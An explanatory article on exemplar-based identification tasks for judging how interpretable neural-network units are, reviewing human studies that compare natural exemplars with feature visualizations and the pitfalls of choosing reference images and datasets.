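# Evaluating neuron interpretability with exemplar-based identification tasks

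## Units, exemplars and identification tasks

An exemplar-based identification task tests whether a person or a machine can learn, from a few examples, what one small part of a neural network responds to. The test-taker looks at inputs that activate the part strongly, then has to pick out another input that does the same, or find the one input in a set that does not. Researchers use the share of correct answers to measure how interpretable the part is. These tasks belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs.

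### Units and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Convolutional networks, a common type of image model, apply each filter at every position in the picture, so a single filter (a channel) produces a grid of activations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) averaged this grid over space to get one number per image.

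A "unit" is whatever a researcher is trying to interpret, including neurons, averaged channels and directions. If a layer has $d$ neurons, its state on an input $x$ is a vector $h(x)$ with $d$ entries. A direction is a fixed vector $v$, also with $d$ entries, and its activation on $x$ is the dot product $v \cdot h(x)$. A single neuron is the case where $v$ has one entry equal to 1 and zeros everywhere else.

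There is more reason to study some directions than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically uses the word "neuron" only for the axes of layers where the architecture makes the axes special, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also passes a running sum from layer to layer. One could rotate the axes of that sum and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the model computes, so there is no particular reason to expect any single axis to mean something.

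### Exemplars and feature visualizations

Once a unit has an activation on every input, a researcher can run a whole dataset through the network and sort it. The inputs at the top are the unit's exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the exemplar set of a neuron $f_i$ as

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\},$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on $x$, and $\eta_i$ is a threshold. Taken literally, $X$ contains every possible image patch of the right size, which nobody can enumerate. In practice Hernandez and colleagues keep 15 strongly activating images from a dataset and set $\eta_i$ at the level that 99% of the neuron's activations stay below. So somebody has chosen a dataset and a cutoff before anyone looks at a picture. They concede that such images do not completely characterize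 what a neuron does in the network, and defend them on the ground that earlier researchers had already put them to use, for instance to find neurons that can trigger a particular class prediction.

A feature visualization is an artificial exemplar. An optimization program creates it by changing the pixels of an image step by step to raise the unit's activation, instead of searching a dataset. Without constraints, this procedure produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make them easier to read. The resulting images can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár in which the "optimal" image for a neuron that responds to random static may be a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the static images that activate the neuron in practice.

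### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic only if it has a mixed set of exemplars and changing its activation influences the network's behaviour for both concepts. Exemplars alone cannot establish that influence.

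The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If each feature is rarely present, the features seldom interfere, so the overlap does little harm. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

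Researchers disagree about whether large networks work this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Exemplars record only a neuron's firing, and this finding is compatible with a neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs.

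Researchers who accepted superposition looked for better units than neurons, and the most common choice is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's state as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision models, with 38 of 3,840 or 7,680 latents active at a time. A latent has an activation on every input, just as a neuron does, so researchers can find its exemplars with the same ranking and apply the same tests.

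### Why naming a pattern is weak evidence

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to look at its top exemplars and say what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs in a set of questions from the website Quora, described historical events with dates in Wikipedia, and described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. Any one of these lists alone would have seemed to explain the neuron. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

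They also ran a control in which two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were exemplars or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random draws, so the exemplars did have something in common. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random. The "neurons" here were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, close to the kind of space where Elhage and colleagues would not expect single axes to be special, so the similar rates are weak evidence about neurons in the strict sense. The result does show that the method often finds convincing patterns for directions that nobody had any reason to think meaningful.

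The problem is that this procedure cannot fail, because the inspector chooses the description after seeing the exemplars, and any ten sentences share some property. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find their own biases confirmed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, collects some of the more embarrassing cases, including SAEs that produced apparently interpretable latents from transformers that had random weights and had learned nothing.

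Even a real pattern in a unit's exemplars may fit several explanations of the unit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that activates on every sentence about these doctors could be detecting doctors or men, and more sentences of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. A list of exemplars also omits inputs that fit the supposed concept but activate the unit only weakly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in the image classifier AlexNet that a standard selectivity score would mark as a butterfly detector, although its activations for butterfly pictures span its entire range, including zero.

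Asking people how sure they are doesn't help either. Colin and colleagues had participants describe SAE latents from six models in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents (3.68), but different people's descriptions of the same latent agreed least for that model.

Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative measurements, and controlled experiments with human subjects. An identification task provides all three. The test-taker can form any idea from the exemplars, but must then use it to make a prediction about a case they have not seen.

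### One trial, step by step

Suppose a unit in an image network responds most strongly to striped textures, but the test-taker does not know this. A researcher ranks 50,000 photographs by the unit's activation and takes nine from the top, such as zebras, a barber's pole, a deck chair and a tiger, as reference exemplars. The researcher places them next to nine photographs from the bottom of the ranking, such as a bowl of soup and a plain wall, for contrast.

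The test-taker then sees two new photographs, called queries. One, a striped awning, is from near the top of the ranking, and the other, a pebble beach, is from near the bottom. The test-taker has to say which of the two also activates the unit strongly. The question need not mention networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people only which set of reference images fits a query better, and had them learn the task through at least five practice trials.

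The correct answer is the awning, as determined by the network's activations on the two photographs, not by a judge's opinion. Someone who learned nothing from the references would have a 50% chance of being right. This is the forced-choice format, which Borowski and colleagues introduced for units inside image networks. The intruder format is related to the word-intrusion test, in which people look for the word that does not belong in a list. The test-taker sees, say, five examples and must find the one that does not activate the unit, so the chance level is 20%.

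How much a correct answer proves depends on the queries. Suppose a test-taker notices the zebras and the tiger and wrongly concludes that the unit detects animals. This idea wouldn't help them choose between the awning and the beach. Given a brown horse and the awning, they would choose the horse, and the wrong answer would expose their mistake. But given a zebra and the bowl of soup, they would answer correctly despite the mistake. This is the doctor-or-man problem again, except that the researcher can now address it by choosing queries for which competing interpretations lead to different answers.

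One trial says almost nothing, since a coin would pass it half the time. Researchers therefore repeat the trial with different references, queries and people. If $c_j$ is 1 when answer $j$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the unit's interpretability score over $n$ trials is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j.$$

The stripe unit scores 0.85, with 34 correct answers in 40 trials. Scores from small numbers of trials are unreliable, because someone guessing at random gets eight or more out of ten right about 5% of the time. Averaging $s$ over many units of a network gives a score for the network.

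### What a score can measure

The probability of a correct answer, $p(u, R, q, t)$, depends on the unit $u$, the references $R$, the queries $q$ and the test-taker $t$. A score estimates the average of $p$ for a particular choice of all four, and the researcher's choice of which to vary determines what the score is evidence about.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel keep the task format fixed while varying the unit across many networks, and they treat each trial as a measurement of one unit. On this reading, the score reflects whether the test-taker can perceive something that the inputs that strongly activate the unit share and other inputs lack. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses reliably but that have no natural human description. A unit that tracked one of those concepts might get a poor score even if it were perfectly consistent.

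Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation by showing people either feature visualizations or natural photographs for the same units. Raw scores are not enough for this comparison, because people may do better than chance with no references at all. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a related task, in which participants judged which of two patches, laid over an image, would change a unit's activation more. Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% of the time without any. The visualizations therefore improved accuracy by about eight percentage points, not the eighteen implied by a comparison with the 50% chance level.

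The score also depends on the test-taker's ability. This may not matter much among people, since Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay participants and participants who knew convolutional networks. It matters more when a program takes the test. A program that is poor at telling textures apart would fail on the stripe unit, and the score alone would not show whether the unit or the program caused the failure.

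## Choosing which of two images activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues designed their forced-choice task to test whether feature visualizations help people predict the behaviour of units inside a network. Researchers had studied image networks with these synthetic pictures for years, often using the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), but nobody had measured whether the pictures help people make such predictions. The task included natural photographs that strongly activate the same unit as a simple baseline. The synthetic pictures were expected to be more helpful than the photographs, but the photographs helped people more.

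### How the task works

Borowski and colleagues used Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has nine modules, each with four parallel branches. For their first experiment, they drew one channel at random from every branch of every module, which gave 36 units, and added nine they picked by hand for looking interpretable.

As in the stripe example, the natural exemplars and the queries came from the two ends of a ranking of 50,000 photographs by activation. One query came from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations. The other should have come from the very top, but because of a bug in the code it came from ranks 91 to 110, which are still within the top 0.25%.

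Ten participants, all of whom knew convolutional networks, sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest and worked through trials of this kind:

1. The sides of the screen showed nine images that activate the unit very weakly and nine that activate it very strongly. These were photographs in one condition and feature visualizations in another. A third condition had no references at all.
2. Two queries stood in the centre. They were photographs in every condition.
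3. The participant clicked on a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) next to one of the queries, so a single click gave both the choice and the confidence rating. There was no time limit, but the computer recorded how long the answer took.
4. A green box then marked the correct query.

Each participant gave 45 main answers per condition, or 450 for the group. They saw the same units in all three conditions but with different queries, so they could not reuse an answer. Occasionally a query was a copy of one of the references, which made the answer obvious to anyone paying attention. Participants missed 2 of these 180 checks.

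Participants got many references, feedback after every trial, and queries from opposite extremes, all of which made the task easier. Borowski and colleagues chose this design to approximate an upper bound on how helpful the images could be, and they warn that people might do worse with less extreme queries. A score of 82% in this task therefore does not mean that someone could pick the more activating image in 82% of ordinary pairs of photographs.

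### Photographs beat feature visualizations

With feature visualizations as references, participants chose correctly 82% of the time (± 4 percentage points, two standard errors). Natural exemplars raised accuracy to 92% (± 2), cutting the error rate by more than half. Without references, participants were close to chance, so nearly all of the improvement over 50% came from the references.

Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers with natural exemplars, so their higher accuracy did not come from taking more time. They rated themselves very confident much more often with natural exemplars, too. Some participants described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand. In a separate task, participants rated how intuitively the visualizations explained a set of strongly activating photographs. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average.

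Participants were right more often with photographs than with feature visualizations in most of the network's layers, but not for every unit. For one unit, only four of the ten participants were right with feature visualizations, while nine were right with photographs. Another unit showed the reverse. With ten answers per condition for each of 45 units, chance alone could produce a few results like these. But if Borowski and colleagues had tested only one kind of reference, they would have called one of these units hard to interpret and the other easy.

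It is also hard to tell how participants chose their answers. They mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects, and a few said they sometimes just ruled out the query that resembled the weakly activating references. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and the reasons for these correct choices remained unclear to them.

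### Experts, laypeople and hand-picked units

A second experiment tested 80 units on 23 people, 10 of whom knew convolutional networks. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected the experts to do better. A sample this small could hide a modest advantage, but it was large enough to show clearly that both groups did better when the references were photographs. The similarity between the groups made it reasonable to run later studies on members of the public, who are far cheaper to recruit than machine learning researchers.

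The second experiment also varied the number and kind of references people saw. In the format that matched the first experiment, accuracy was 91% with natural exemplars, almost the same as before, and 72% with feature visualizations, down from 82%. The first experiment's result for visualizations is therefore less reliable than its result for natural exemplars, and the gap between the two kinds of reference may well be wider than ten points.

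Zimmermann and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later repeated the comparison online with 130 participants per condition, using units from one of the four branches. Participants chose the correct image 84% of the time with natural exemplars and 65% with feature visualizations. Accuracy was lower than in the laboratory in both conditions, but the gap was again 19 points.

Borowski and colleagues included the nine hand-picked units because papers about feature visualization tend to print attractive examples, and readers can't tell whether the rest look as good. Most of the nine came from a selection of especially interpretable units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant for visualizations (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). The difference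 was significant when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two conditions (p = 0.035), and they concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small. Nine units, all from the same type of branch, are not enough to establish the size of the effect. But participants mostly didn't struggle with the random units, which suggests that the published examples were not wildly unrepresentative.

### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

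The queries in these trials were photographs. People given photographs as references only had to compare them with other photographs, while people given feature visualizations had to relate strange synthetic images to natural ones. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization early, when the activations matched those of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

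They anticipated the objection that natural exemplars have an advantage when the query images are also natural, and gave two replies. First, people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how it behaves on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. Second, supporters of feature visualization had often presented its independence from natural images as a strength, because an optimizer that can produce any image should be able to capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. That precision, if it exists, should help people predict responses to photographs, but the visualizations helped less than a few other photographs did.

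These replies support the practical conclusion that a person who wants to guess which photograph will activate a unit should look at photographs. They are less convincing about which kind of image shows more accurately what the unit responds to, because a person can pass the test with a wrong idea of the unit, like the test-taker who mistook the stripe unit for an animal detector. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the top photographs will show whole dogs, and a participant who thinks it is a dog detector will still answer every question correctly.

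The best argument for feature visualization is that it can help separate features that occur together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone can hardly show which of the two activates a unit. Optimization should produce the rest of the face only if the face also raises the activation. On this view, feature visualizations were meant to supplement exemplars, not replace them, by isolating the part of the picture that matters. Borowski and colleagues' first experiment could not test this because it never showed feature visualizations and exemplars together and never asked about parts of a picture.

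### Covering part of the picture

Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task, the one with two patches, does ask about parts. They start from a photograph $x$ that activates the unit very strongly and cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels with a patch in the average colour of the pixels underneath. The side of the square is 40% of the side of the image. Write $x_m$ for the photograph with the patch at position $m$, and $f$ for the unit's activation. They try all positions and keep two:

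$$m^{+} = \arg\max_m f(x_m), \qquad m^{-} = \arg\min_m f(x_m).$$

The patch reduces the unit's activation least in the first version and most in the second, presumably because in the second it covers whatever the unit was responding to. The participant sees both versions and has to say which one activates the unit more strongly. The instructions describe this in non-technical language, as choosing the image the machine favours.

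The task is designed this way because someone who understands what causes an effect should be able to predict what happens when the cause is removed. Suppose one version of a dog photo has a patch over the eyes and the other has a patch over the legs. A participant who understands that the eye unit responds to eyes will choose the version in which they are still visible, while one who thinks it detects whole dogs has no good way to choose, because the dog is in both. Unlike in the original task, participants get no credit for identifying a feature that merely tends to appear in the same photographs as the cause.

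Covering part of a photograph could disrupt the network so badly that its activations no longer mean much. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's five most likely labels before and after the covering, and found agreement for 97.8% of the images.

The main experiment covered 18 of the units that Borowski and colleagues had used. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images:

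| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine feature visualizations | 68% |
| Nine natural exemplars | 66–67% |
| Five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but the differences between kinds were not significant. The argument for feature visualizations is that they isolate the cause of an activation and photographs do not. If so, they should have been clearly better in this task, but they led by a point or two at most. Researchers often use the two kinds of image side by side, and the mixed condition tested whether they work best that way. It brought no improvement either.

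The blurred condition, however, makes the result harder to interpret. Its references show participants exactly where to look by blurring everything outside the most important patch, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Some limit in the task itself may therefore keep people below 70% however good the references are. If so, the tie between photographs and feature visualizations is weaker evidence against the visualizations than it looks. The tie still means that nobody has shown the advantage that supporters of the visualizations described.

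### Why the references helped so little

Feature visualizations raised accuracy far more in the laboratory experiment than in the occlusion task. Part of this difference comes from the participants, and repeating the original task online helps isolate that part.

| Task | Participants | No references | Feature visualizations | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | 10, laboratory | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
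| Two different photographs (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 260, online | not tested | 65% | 84% |
| One photograph with two patches (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 50 per condition, online | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

Online participants with feature visualizations did about equally well in both tasks, but the score without references went up and the score with photographs went down a lot.

The score without references went up because the picture itself contains hints. A patch over a bird probably matters more than a patch over the sky behind it, whatever the unit is. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a few simple rules. Always choosing the version in which the patch hides less of the main object gives 63%, as does always choosing the version in which it covers the more uniform area. Neither rule uses information about the unit, yet participants with the best references beat them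 by only about five percentage points.

The photographs probably lost their advantage because both queries are now the same photograph, differing only in the position of a grey-brown square. In the original task, the queries could differ in subject, colour, texture and setting at once, and a participant could match any of these to the references. Natural exemplars contain many such cues, but most of them are useless when only the square's position differs.

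Some trials were also simply hard. The patches have a fixed size and shape, they can overlap, and the feature that matters may not fit neatly under either of them. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far apart the two versions were with the ratio

$$\frac{f(x_{m^{+}}) - f(x_{m^{-}})}{f(x)},$$

and found that it varied widely even though every photograph was among the most strongly activating ones for its unit. People tended to do better when the ratio was larger. Performance also depended heavily on the unit. A few units stood out as easy, and one scored clearly below chance, which means that whatever people believed about it was systematically wrong.

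Carelessness does not seem to explain the participants' scores. Participants had to get every practice trial right before they could begin (except in the condition without references, where the practice trials had no obvious answers), and the researchers excluded anyone who failed checks on attention and timing. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the public.

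### Newer visualization methods

All of these results concern one visualization method, from 2017. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might do better. Newer ones do produce nicer pictures.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, set out to fix a problem with the older method, which fills its images with fine-grained noise when the network is large and modern. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases to raise the unit's activation:

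$$x^{*} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi^{*}}\right), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its waves; $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of natural photographs; and $\varphi^{*}$ is the best set of phases that the optimizer finds.

To test whether this helps people, Fel and colleagues ran a version of the occlusion task. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the patch that reduced the unit's activation least was usually on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved this patch onto a different object or another part of the same object.

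They then analysed responses from 174 participants, each of whom saw MACO images, images from the 2017 method, or neither. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing neither. A version without the mask that hides unimportant areas multiplied the odds by 2.5, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right 75% to 79% of the time with MACO images. MACO also clearly beat the 2017 method, which this time was not significantly better than showing neither.

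This is good evidence that MACO improves on its predecessor. It doesn't reverse the earlier finding about photographs, because Fel and colleagues had no condition with natural exemplars. They also tested only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a category such as peacock, broccoli or hot dog. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization knows what to look for in the queries. Most units inside a network don't correspond to a named category, and Borowski and colleagues wanted to understand those units.

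*VITAL* (2025) departs further from the original idea of simply maximizing a unit's activation. Its method adjusts an image until the activations across several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of real images. For a unit inside the network, the real images are the patches of training photographs that activate the unit most. The optimizer also gives more weight to the activations that contribute most to the unit, to keep background such as a meadow behind an animal out of the picture.

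In the main human study for VITAL, 58 people rated visualizations and described them in words, which does not test whether they can predict what activates a unit. Another study, with 42 people, followed the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues and Fel and colleagues. It included nine randomly chosen units from inside ResNet50, another image classifier. Participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. They were also somewhat more confident with VITAL.

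These scores are far higher than the 68% that Zimmermann and colleagues found, and it is hard to know why because *VITAL* reports no score for people without references. Given the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot, the oldest method's 87% could mean that the visualizations were very helpful or that the questions were very easy. The differences between methods are also small in absolute terms. If 42 people each answered three questions per method, the percentages would correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, and VITAL would lead MACO by eight answers.

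*VITAL* reports no score for natural exemplars in this test either. The comparison would have been easy to add, since the method starts by collecting the patches of photographs that activate the unit most strongly. The 58 participants in the larger study had also already seen such patches, which they used as the standard for rating the synthetic images.

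## Which exemplars are shown as references

Before a trial begins, a researcher has to choose between photographs and feature visualizations, and decide how many references to show, whether to include images that activate the unit weakly, how varied the set should be and which dataset to rank. Each of these choices can change the score for the same unit.

### How many references, and from which end of the ranking

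Participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment had pointed out that if they could tell which query resembled the weakly activating references, the other query had to be the answer. The second experiment therefore compared four reference schemes: one strongly activating image, one strong and one weak, nine strong, and nine of each. The 80 units were split into four sets of 20. Each participant saw a different set under each scheme, and the pairing of sets and schemes rotated from one participant to the next. The 23 participants each answered 20 questions per scheme, so each percentage is based on 460 answers.

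Accuracy with photographs rose from 73% (± 4 points) for a single strongly activating image to 91% for nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. With feature visualizations, it rose only from 64% to 72%. Adding more images and adding weakly activating ones both tended to improve accuracy, which was higher with photographs in all four schemes.

The photographs probably gained more because a single photograph is so ambiguous. A zebra on grass could mean that the unit responds to stripes, animals, grass or black-and-white pictures, and adding a photograph of a barber's pole rules out most of these. A single visualization is less ambiguous, so a second one adds less. Borowski and colleagues also required the optimizer to produce nine visualizations that differed from one another, and they suspect that this made some of them worse.

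The conditions with one and nine references differed in how extreme the photographs were, as well as in their number. By design, a single reference and its query came from the top 40 photographs, while sets of nine came from the top 200 (in practice the top 110, because of the bug in the code). A more extreme reference should help if it makes any difference, so the true benefit of the larger set may be slightly bigger than measured.

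Weakly activating references raise a different problem because they may have a pattern of their own. Borowski and colleagues measured each channel just before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the lowest-ranked images push the channel far below zero. If the weak references for the stripe unit all show printed text, a participant can answer correctly by rejecting a page of text, without noticing any stripes. The network discards much of the difference between slightly and very negative values, so what this participant has learned may hardly matter to later layers. A researcher who only wants to know what activates the unit could use random photographs for contrast instead.

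### Exemplars of several kinds

Nine references are better than one only if they add information, but variety also makes the task harder. Borowski and colleagues looked at the units on which participants did worst, and the reference images seemed to them too diverse. A researcher can therefore raise a unit's score by choosing nine exemplars that look alike, even if the unit responds to much more than those nine show.

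Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the different types of image that activate a unit its facets. In the classifier they studied, the output unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the parking lot. An optimizer that starts from random noise tends to mix colours and objects from several facets in one picture. To prevent this, they sort the exemplars before they draw anything:

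1. Collect the images that activate the unit strongly. For a unit inside the network, they take the top 1,000 of 50,000.
2. Record the activations of a whole layer for each image, and compress long lists of activations to 50 numbers.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a program that puts images with similar activations close together.
4. Divide the map into $k$ clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ centres. They used $k = 10$ for output units.
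5. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre, and start the optimizer from this blurry average instead of from noise.

For the bell pepper unit, the resulting pictures include a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers still on the plant. A unit's facets looked much the same in the first two layers, but differed more and more from the third layer on. At the most varied, one unit's facets included both a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches.

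A researcher who prefers photographs can stop after the fourth step and show participants the images nearest to each centre. The number of clusters needs care because k-means returns however many the researcher specifies, even for a unit that responds to one thing. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) instead merges the top 100 images step by step until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen distance, so the count still depends on that distance. With this method, one unit had a single cluster, another had two, and most of the units examined in one layer showed some polysemanticity.

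Two inputs can also be similar in ways that have no effect on the unit. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) deals with this by multiplying a neuron's input activations by its input weights, entry by entry, before measuring distances. Inputs then count as similar only if they are similar in ways that affect the neuron.

A unit with several clusters may be faceted rather than polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron faceted if its clusters share a meaning, as with a cutlery neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if they don't, as with dice and poetry. The paper acknowledges that "shared meaning" is a subjective standard. In an identification task, a narrow reference set is less of a problem for a faceted unit, because someone who has seen knives and forks can guess that a spoon belongs with them, while someone who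 has seen only dice would not guess poetry.

### A unit whose top nine hide half of what it does

Suppose that a unit responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Among 50,000 photographs, 500 show cat faces and 500 show car fronts, and the rest barely activate the unit. Activations for cats are normally distributed around 8 and those for cars around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The expected numbers of cats and cars above an activation of $t$ are

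$$N_{\text{cat}}(t) = 500\,\Phi(8 - t), \qquad N_{\text{car}}(t) = 500\,\Phi(6 - t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The nine strongest images lie above roughly $t = 10.1$. At that level there are about nine cats and 0.01 cars, so the top nine will almost certainly all be cats. Above $t = 5$, however, there are 499 cats and 421 cars. Cars make up 46% of the images that clearly activate the unit, and a participant who studies the top nine won't see any of them. Even if the activations for cars were centred on 7, the top nine would contain only cats about 60% of the time.

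If the strongly activating query also comes from the very top, it will be another cat, and the unit will score close to 100%. If the query can be any image with an activation above 5, the participant has to guess whenever it is a car, and the expected score falls to 0.54 × 100% + 0.46 × 50% = 77%.

Something like this gap between facets occurs in language models. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations for texts on labelled topics. They found that a neuron's activations for each topic tend to form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, often with limited overlap between topics. One neuron in a Llama model was mainly associated with science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. A researcher who looked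 only at the upper end would slightly misunderstand this neuron. The distributions overlap much more in early layers and for neurons with weak links to the topics. Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" for single coordinates of a layer's state, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT, so the finding may not apply to neurons in the strict sense.

One remedy is to take references from the whole activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's activations into ranges, labels each one separately, and counts a unit as non-polysemantic only if all the labels are related. However, the lowest range almost never corresponded to a specific concept, so references from it would mostly add noise.

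After clustering the exemplars, a researcher can show people a mixed set, with perhaps five cats and four cars, or a separate set for each cluster. The mixed set tests whether people can handle everything the unit responds to at once, while the separate sets test whether each facet makes sense alone. The cat-and-car unit might score badly with the mixed set and very well with both separate sets. Separate scores are more informative if the researcher also reports the number of clusters. Otherwise, a unit with six unrelated facets could look as interpretable as a unit with one.

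### The same unit in another dataset

Clustering can only find facets that the dataset contains. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT, for example, neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in each dataset.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran BERT on 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. It ranked the sentences in each collection separately by activation and took the top ten from each. The annotators covered 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random draws of sentences, and knew which collection each set of sentences came from.

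Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. When they compared two collections on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. Pooling the collections into one ranking would not reliably solve this, because sentences from a single collection could fill most of the top places.

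The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. This explains why random directions yielded patterns as often as neurons did. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

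The third cause is the annotators. One found patterns in 56% of the directions they looked at, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some associations did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal bands and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. By chance, the rate would be 1.7% in one collection and, if the collections were independent, less than one in ten million in all four. So the neurons do have stable associations, but most patterns found in one collection are not among them.

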